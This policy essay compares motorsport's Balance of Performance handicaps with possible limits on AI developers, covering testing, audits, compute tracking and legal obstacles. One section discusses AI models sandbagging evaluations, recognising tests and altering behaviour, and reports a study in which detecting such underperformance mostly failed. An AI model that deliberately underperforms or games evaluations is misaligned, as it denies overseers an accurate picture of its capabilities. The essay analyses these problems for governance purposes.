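Toyota won at Imola and BMW at Spa, and the two then finished first and second at Le Mans, according to Pit Debrief's *Toyota claims sixth Le Mans crown* (2026). It is mildly encouraging that the early winners also did best at the most important race. But strategy helped BMW at Spa and Toyota at Le Mans, so these results don't reveal much about who was hiding speed.

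### Why Hypercar has no success handicaps

A success handicap depends on race results instead of lap times. *WEC's divisive 'success handicap' plan explained* (The Race, 2025) describes the version used in LMGT3, the WEC's class for GT cars. A win in either of the last two races slows a car by 0.24% a lap, a second place by 0.16% and a third place by 0.08%. Championship position also counts, and a car that leads the standings after two straight wins gets the maximum handicap of 0.72%. Over a six-hour race, 0.24% is about 52 seconds.

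The organisers could do the same in Hypercar, except at Le Mans, but have chosen not to. Famin warned that eight races would produce "a sandbagging championship", and told Sportscar365 that BoP was complicated enough without a third layer.

The warning about sandbagging is debatable. A team can influence a rolling BoP by lapping slowly, and a comfortable leader can do that and still win. To avoid a success handicap, however, a team has to give up places and points. On the LMGT3 figures, deliberately finishing second instead of first would save a team about 17 seconds in each of the next two six-hour races, before counting any change in its championship position, and that is rarely worth giving up a win. Japan's Super GT series has used success ballast since 1994 and removes all of it for the final race, so nobody can gain an advantage there by losing earlier.

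Famin's objection would be stronger if the organisers used both systems together, because a team could then earn two reductions from one slow race. The short season also matters, because a handicap that lasts two races covers a quarter of it.

A success handicap for AI might depend on revenue or the number of users. A developer could avoid it only by turning customers away, so it would be hard to game. But it would not limit a model the developer kept for its own research, and a model's popularity is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

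### What each defence costs

The sensors on a Hypercar's driveshafts let the organisers check its power as well as its energy use. The FIA previously relied on engine tests. Its chief technical and safety officer, Xavier Mestelan Pinon, says in Autosport's *How a hidden revolution has improved GT racing* that it was "more or less impossible" to make these tests very accurate. Now a team can't secretly turn its engine down and then ask for help because the engine is weak. But the sensors are expensive and difficult to calibrate, and the FIA has reportedly hired extra staff to manage them. In 2023 a faulty sensor forced a Toyota into the pits during a race in Portugal.

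The FIA's 2026 regulations also require manufacturers to supply accurate data for the BoP calculation, and their declarations are binding. The organisers can demand any other data they consider useful and require extra sensors to collect it. The stewards can punish a breach even after the race. These rules cost little to apply, but they only catch false data, and a driver who deliberately brakes ten metres early still gives the organisers accurate data about a slow lap.

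| Defence | What a team could still hide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | How fast the car could corner | Equipment, calibration and staff |
| Simulation from design data | Little, if the inspection is sound | Errors that race results can't correct |
| Binding data declarations | Speed the driver chooses not to use | Checking the data |
| Secrecy about the method | Anything, if the team is willing to gamble | Outsiders can't check the organisers' work |
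| More races in the sample | Speed, but the team must hide it for longer | Slower response to real improvements |

Secrecy may have the greatest drawbacks of these for a public authority. *Why WEC's BoP secrecy stance is set to backfire* (2026), an opinion piece on *Motorsport.com*, objects that secrecy prevents the public from judging the competition. An AI developer under a secret formula would have a more serious complaint, because it could not tell whether the authority had treated it fairly.

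### Weak tests and models that underperform

Somebody has to drive a car slowly or turn its engine down to hide its speed. An AI developer may hide a model's ability, but the model may also hide it without being told to.

The easiest way for a developer to hide a model's performance is to test it badly. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, and a developer that wanted a low score could put less effort into this. It could give the model little time to reason, few attempts and only basic tools. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did much worse on visual puzzles by itself than with Poetiq's software. A developer that reported only the lower score would be telling the truth, and it could point out that the better test cost far more.

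An authority could deal with much of this by running the tests itself. It would need a generous budget and the developer's best scaffolding, which the developer would have to hand over under something like the FIA's binding declarations. A determined developer might still train its model to do badly in the authority's tests.

A newer problem is that the model itself may hide its performance. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that frontier models can often recognise a test. This can change their behaviour, though the studies collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) show that the effects vary and are sometimes small.

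*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An authority facing the same problem could borrow racing's rule for new cars and assume the model is as capable as the best ones until somebody obtains a credible result, which would give its developer a good reason to help.

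A model can also underperform by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it from ordinary tests. An authority that used unlearning to handicap a model might therefore see its score fall and wrongly conclude that the ability was gone.

### Fine-tuning and audits

The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic about catching companies that make their models underperform. It suggests fine-tuning the model on the kind of task being tested, which in its case is AI research. A model that already has the ability should need very little training to show it, while one without it would have to learn it. The group also suggests having automated AI auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs that it had trained a model to sandbag.

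Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic provide the best evidence on the first idea. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability in certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. Without retraining the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It found one of the underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Once it could train the models, it found the one it had missed, but it still scored two out of five, slightly worse than guessing.

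More encouragingly, training on a single correct example of the tested task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in the same experiment. Detection remained a problem because the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That may not matter much for setting a handicap, because the authority needs to know how capable a model is and doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated. It could fine-tune every model before testing it and use the higher score. Honest developers might complain that the fine-tuned model was better than the product they sold, but the authority could reply that customers might make the same improvement. If the authority fined developers for sandbagging on this evidence, however, it would often punish innocent ones.

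Two stronger reasons for doubt are that the training worked only when the examples came from the tested task, and that the tests had clear right answers. An authority can easily write out the solution to a mathematics problem, but it can't easily supply a perfect example of a month-long AI research project, and it may have no example at all of something that no human can do.

The sandbagging models were also fairly artificial, because the researchers had built them all from one open-weight model and trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model might be harder to restore if it underperformed because of goals it had developed during training. The study had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of testers, which is too few to give a reliable success rate.

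The experiment is weaker evidence about the AI Futures Project's second idea, because the testers could not see how the models were made. An auditor with access to a company's training records would have a much better chance of finding deliberate sabotage, which requires somebody to write the code and run it. Weak testing would be harder to detect, because the auditor would have to notice work that nobody did. If the model underperformed without anybody intending it, there might be no suspicious decision to find. The company would also produce far more research than people could read, so the authority would have to trust the AI auditors, which might underperform in the same way.

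The group's optimism therefore seems reasonable when a company trains a model to fail at tasks with known answers. It is much less justified for the most advanced research tasks, the ones the group most wants to measure.

### Competition for customers

Competition may reduce the incentive to hide performance. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. Ratchet effects, in which workers hold back output to avoid this response, were substantial without competition in the labour market but nearly disappeared with it.

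AI developers compete hard for customers, who want the best model and publish their own tests. This is like making the first race more valuable in the two-race example. A developer could hardly tell the authority that a model was mediocre while advertising it as the best in the world.

The experiment is only loosely comparable, because workers can look for another employer but a developer can't choose another regulator. Competition also gives no protection when customers never see the ability. A company can keep a model internal, and safeguards may prevent ordinary users from discovering how good a public model is at hacking.

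### Hiding under a ceiling

A common ceiling would remove much of the incentive to hide performance, but not all of it. On the invented scale, existing safeguards can handle any model that scores up to 60. Under a ceiling of 60, a developer whose model scores 50 would have no reason to hide its performance, even if its nearest rival scored 40. Under a parity rule that allowed a five-point gap, the same developer would want its model to appear to score 45. The parity rule would give the leader this incentive at every level of performance, however safe the models were.

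Under a ceiling, developers have an incentive to hide performance only when their models score near the limit. A developer whose model scores 63 needs to hide just a few points to stay in business, and that model is by definition dangerous. The authority would have fewer cheats to look for, but each would matter more. It could at least concentrate its most expensive tests on models that scored close to the limit.

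An authority enforcing a fixed limit could also allow for some cheating in advance. If it thought developers could hide up to 10 points, it could set the limit at a measured score of 50 to keep real scores at or below 60. A parity rule has no equivalent margin because it compares two scores, either of which may be too low. Two models that were really 5 points apart could appear to be 15 apart, or 5 apart in the wrong order.

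Hypercar's power limits work like this kind of ceiling. Gus Beteli, Aston Martin Racing's head of performance, says the aim is to be on the power target all the time, because a car over it gets a penalty and a car under it is slow. The FIA can measure a car's power at its driveshafts whether or not the team cooperates, but nobody has an equivalent sensor for an AI model's full capabilities.

A ceiling also stops protecting against the ratchet effect if the authority lowers it whenever models improve faster than expected. The AI Futures Project's adjustable compute shares would have this problem in a milder form. A company that revealed a more capable model could bring tighter limits on itself, although the limits would also apply to its rivals.

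## Running the scheme: authority, verification and those who stay out

To use any of these defences, an authority would need the power to demand data and make binding decisions. In the WEC, the WEC Committee has that power over BoP. Under the FIA's 2026 sporting regulations, only the committee may design or change the system, and its decisions on how to apply it are final. It can also share the data it demands from manufacturers with outsiders for analysis.

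The regulations treat the measuring equipment similarly. Every car must carry FIA-approved torque and fuel-flow meters, and only readings from these meters count. If a meter fails, the FIA and ACO can use any other method they choose. No team may challenge the meters' reliability, or the choice of fallback, before any authority or court. Teams must keep their meters calibrated and working, and officials can take one for laboratory checks at any time during an event. If a car gets faster while its meter is faulty, the stewards treat that as an aggravating circumstance.

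Nobody can appeal against a decision to accept or reject a car's homologation, and the committee also declared its published BoP decisions final. A practical reason is that courts are slow. If Ferrari could have gone to court over the 9 kW it lost before São Paulo in 2025, the race would probably have been over before a judge ruled.

### The comment ban and the missing tables

The regulations also forbid manufacturers, teams and drivers from trying to influence BoP or commenting on how it works or on its results. This rule dates from 2023, and The Race's *The consequences of IMSA adopting WEC's 'gag order' policy* found only one official penalty under it. In July 2024, Toyota's team director, Rob Leupen, answered a journalist's questions about BoP. Officials imposed a €10,000 fine, suspended for the rest of the season on condition that there was no similar offence.

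Most people in the paddock have resorted to hints, and some call BoP "she who shall not be named". Others have been blunter, and both Coletta's remark about Monday excuses and Floury's criticism came while the ban was in force. A rarely enforced rule may do little to stop criticism, but it lets officials choose whom to punish.

IMSA, which runs the main American endurance series, adopted a similar ban for 2026, just over two weeks before its biggest race, the Daytona 24 Hours. IMSA alone decides whether a remark breaks the rule, whatever the speaker intended. In 2025, IMSA changed its BoP method after Porsche dominated the first four races. The Race credits those results to strategy and consistency, which BoP is not supposed to cancel. When Porsche later finished eighth and tenth at Watkins Glen, its team boss said only that the result was "out of our hands".

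In 2026 the WEC's organisers also stopped publishing the BoP tables because, Famin said, the figures are meaningless without each car's confidential homologation data. He has a point, since the cars with the highest power-to-weight ratios at São Paulo in 2025 were not the favourites.

Autosport's *Why the WEC's BoP blackout is a bad call for all parties* (2026), an opinion piece, replies that incomplete figures are still useful. Toyota won at Imola in 2026 partly because it kept its tyres on longer than Ferrari. Weight affects tyre wear, so the two cars' minimum weights would have helped explain why Toyota could do this. The writer had also heard the organisers' argument before. In 2016 they introduced an automatic BoP for GT cars and, he recalls, promised to release the algorithm, but never did.

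Famin hoped that secrecy would reduce speculation. *Why WEC's BoP secrecy stance is set to backfire* predicts the opposite, because a team can now blame any poor result on BoP and no outsider can contradict it. For example, outsiders cannot check whether Genesis had the least favourable handicap at Imola because its car was new.

The critics have the better case. Anyone could see from the 2025 tables how sharply the organisers changed Cadillac's handicap between São Paulo and Bahrain. Together with the results, those figures gave people good reason to ask whether the organisers had made a mistake, though they didn't prove it.

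### Whether a public regulator could act this way

A government agency in the United States or the European Union almost certainly couldn't copy all of this. A racing team accepts the FIA's authority when it enters, but an agency imposes its decisions on companies that may never have agreed to them, so the law gives those companies more protection.

In the US, a company can usually ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or outside its powers, and the agency has to defend its reasoning. A ban on criticising the regulator would very probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a company to be heard before an authority takes a decision against it, to see its own file, to receive reasons and to go to court.

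Even the FIA may not be able to keep the courts out entirely with its "no court" clauses. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU courts must be able to review sports arbitration awards for compliance with basic principles of EU law. The case was between the Belgian football club RFC Seraing and FIFA, football's world governing body.

Some secrecy would be lawful, since regulators routinely protect trade secrets. In American anti-dumping cases, which concern unfairly cheap imports, companies' lawyers can see rivals' confidential figures if they agree not to share them with their clients. An AI authority could publish its method and each developer's limit but keep its test questions and the developers' technical data private. Approved experts could then check the calculation on each company's behalf under a similar agreement.

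The length of legal proceedings would be harder to deal with. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could do so only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

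BoP couldn't operate under that test. A five-point lead over rivals on an index doesn't by itself make a model an imminent threat. And if every adjustment needed a hearing first, many would be out of date by the time they took effect. An authority could avoid the delay by applying a limit at once and letting the developer challenge it afterwards. That would be fairer than the WEC's system and nearly as fast, but a developer that won its case might already have lost months of sales, and the government might have to compensate it.

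### Why manufacturers stay and AI developers might not

Car makers tolerate the committee because they want to race at Le Mans, but they know they can leave. A team that withdraws must notify the FIA by registered letter and gets no refund of its entry fee. The regulations set a €10,000 fine for ignoring these formalities, which is trivial compared with a Hypercar team's budget.

Porsche left the WEC's top class at the end of 2025. Its profits had fallen sharply that year, which gave it a strong reason to cut spending whatever it thought of the handicaps. It kept racing its Hypercar in IMSA under a different version of BoP, so opposition to balancing in general can't have been its main reason for leaving. Frustration with the WEC's version may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

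When Porsche left the WEC, its factory team gave up any chance of winning the championship, and its rivals carried on without it. An AI developer that stayed outside a scheme would still compete with the developers inside it, who would be progressing more slowly because of the limits on their capabilities.

The size of this advantage depends on how strict the scheme is. If its members slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, an outsider that starts L months behind and continues at full speed will catch up after

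L / (1 − s)

months. A reasonable value for L comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

| Members' speed | Time for an outsider six months behind to catch up |
|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 5 years |
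| 75% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| Complete pause | 6 months |

This assumes the outsider has enough chips to keep going at full speed. It also ignores distillation, which would probably help the outsider most while it was behind. Still, it suggests a mild scheme could survive for some time with only a few members, while a strict one would need nearly everybody. BoP would have an extra difficulty if it held the leading member back to the level of the second-best, because the outsider would then have less ground to make up.

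A government can create an incentive like the chance to race at Le Mans by controlling access to its market. A developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules, wherever it is based. But this only works on companies that want to sell there, so it wouldn't reach a foreign developer that worked for its own government or one that kept its best model for internal research.

### What could replace the torque meter

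An authority that could make developers join would still have to check that they kept to their limits. In racing, a torque meter is ideal for this because it measures the power that reaches the wheels. The nearest substitute in AI measures an input, the amount of computation, and works only if the authority knows where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Chips are fairly easy to track when they are new, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The authority could record each chip's serial number at the factory and require owners to report sales and moves. It could then estimate the computation used in a training run:

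total operations = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × seconds

The second figure has to be the chips' actual speed, which is often half their advertised maximum or less. The authority would also have to tell training from ordinary use, which is becoming harder. In much of modern post-training, the model generates many answers, a program scores them and the developer trains the model on the results. While the model is generating answers, the chips do much the same work as when customers use the model.

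For this reason, and because a compute count doesn't measure improvements in algorithms, an authority would probably want people inside the companies as well. The WEC watches its teams closely. Each team must install a surveillance camera over its working area and keep the view clear throughout the event, and the organisers store the recordings for 14 days. During a race, a team usually has ten minutes after its car enters the pit lane to hand over the car's data.

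The AI equivalent would be resident auditors who could test internal models and read the training records. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

It matters who employs the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for regulation, notes that the blueprint relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. With only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent. By comparison, the WEC Committee handles eight manufacturers. But the institute also warns that the strength of a rule requiring assessment before release depends on whether the agency behind it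 has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

The White House has started with private auditing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unlike a racing inspector, whom the teams cannot hire, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has an obvious reason to be lenient.

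### A plan to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have published one of the most detailed plans for verifying limits on AI between countries that don't trust each other. They want the US and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and the coalition would try to bring in as many other countries as possible.

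This is a ceiling rather than Balance of Performance, because every member would face the same limits. But a scheme with individual handicaps would need much the same inspections.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the maximum computation, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times. The paper sets the limits this cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

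To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the inspectors' work.

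The next table shows why access would have to be continuous. It assumes that each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its maximum at low precision.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

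The cap of 16 chips looks sensible by this measure, because a hidden group of that size would need two years to reach the banned level, though only a week to reach the level that requires approval. An operator with 100,000 chips could reach the banned level in a few hours, so a monthly audit of a large data centre would be nearly useless.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine the cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, fewer than two chips could do what 16 can do now after two years, and one would be more than enough after three. At the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated, one chip would be enough within two years. Although inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips, they can't search every home and office for a single one.

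The coalition would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or that threatens the verification system. The paper calls this undesirable but necessary. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Nothing in motor racing is so intrusive, because Ferrari's engineers can design any car they like as long as they don't race it.

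Countries that stayed out would first face controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then unspecified "other means" of disrupting the project. The WEC can only refuse a car entry, which is enough because an excluded car can't win the race.

The paper acknowledges several weak points in the plan. A state might run a secret project, or a country outside the agreement might build superintelligence first. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and a government could misuse its new powers over chips and researchers. Because the chips would remain in place, a country that openly quit could resume training quickly. The table suggests such a country might pass the limit within hours, though training a frontier model would take much longer. A new approach to AI that needed little computation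 would also defeat most of the checks.

The most urgent of these problems may be how good existing models already are. The paper says its plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but it was written before the advances of 2026. It also warns that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as limit training. That point may be close. According to Axios, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

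Replacing the common limit with BoP would make the politics even harder. The paper lists the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of its plan, even though the limits are equal. Under individual handicaps, the US would have to accept tighter restrictions than China because it was ahead. Any American government would probably refuse, and China would probably not let American officials calculate the handicap.

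### Powers on the books and on paper

The EU has the strongest general powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change them. But the Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission's powers cover models that stay inside a company.

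Hashim and colleagues compare three serious US proposals, none of them law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version, from July 2026, would have based its requirements on the developer's size. A small company with the best model in the world could then have faced lighter rules than a large company with a mediocre model, which is the reverse of BoP.

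Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as compute. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

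Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors intend those orders for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and they promise due process for companies. The best models would gain about 20 points on the current Epoch index in 18 months if they kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, which is as much as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

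There is much less in place internationally. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so these commitments do not cover them, just as a racing series cannot balance the cars of major manufacturers that do not enter.

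| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power | Could it restrict one developer? | Could it do so only because the developer was ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Order a model off the market | Yes, for breaches or serious risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Block a dangerous model | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refuse approval for release | Yes | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limit the growth of capabilities | Yes | Apparently not |
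| Paris Call | Signed | None | No | No |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Proposal | Ban large training runs | Only for breaking the common rules | No |

EU law already lets a regulator single out one company, and all of the American proposals would too. But the regulator would have to point to a danger or a breach, and could not act just because the company was ahead of a rival.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing BoP, because CAISI could perhaps set a tighter bound for one company than for another. CAISI could reasonably justify the difference if the leading model were more dangerous. The difference would be much harder to justify if two models were equally safe and CAISI slowed one to help the other catch up. A true capability handicap would need a law that made parity an aim in itself, and none of these proposals does.

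### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

Developers might agree on limits among themselves, without a new law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that this could look like collusion. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", unless they meet strict conditions for an exemption. An agreement to delay better AI models would seem to fall within this prohibition.

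The car industry offers a precedent for this risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The companies had the technology to do better, and the case involved no price-fixing.

AI developers would have a more sympathetic motive, since the car makers' agreement left the air dirtier and theirs would be meant to prevent harm. That might not protect them under US law. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous and left that kind of judgement to Congress.

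A company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and competitors in the US can generally lobby the government together. Axios reports that Altman had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the Pacing the Frontier statement. If a government then imposed a legal limit, the companies would be obeying an order instead of making a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt a specific safety agreement from competition law, as it has long allowed such exemptions for some defence and emergency planning.

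An authority would need to remain independent of the developers. Hypercar manufacturers helped to negotiate the 2023 BoP guidelines and later voted on whether to keep the system. If AI companies helped to decide one another's limits, their discussions could raise competition-law concerns because they might extend to other matters.

The handicaps could also reveal sensitive information. If the authority announced that one developer's internal model needed a tighter limit, every rival would learn of a large advance that the developer might otherwise have kept private for months. The authority could reduce this problem by publishing limits for models already on sale and delaying publication of those for internal models. In the meantime, approved experts would have to check the unpublished limits on the public's behalf.
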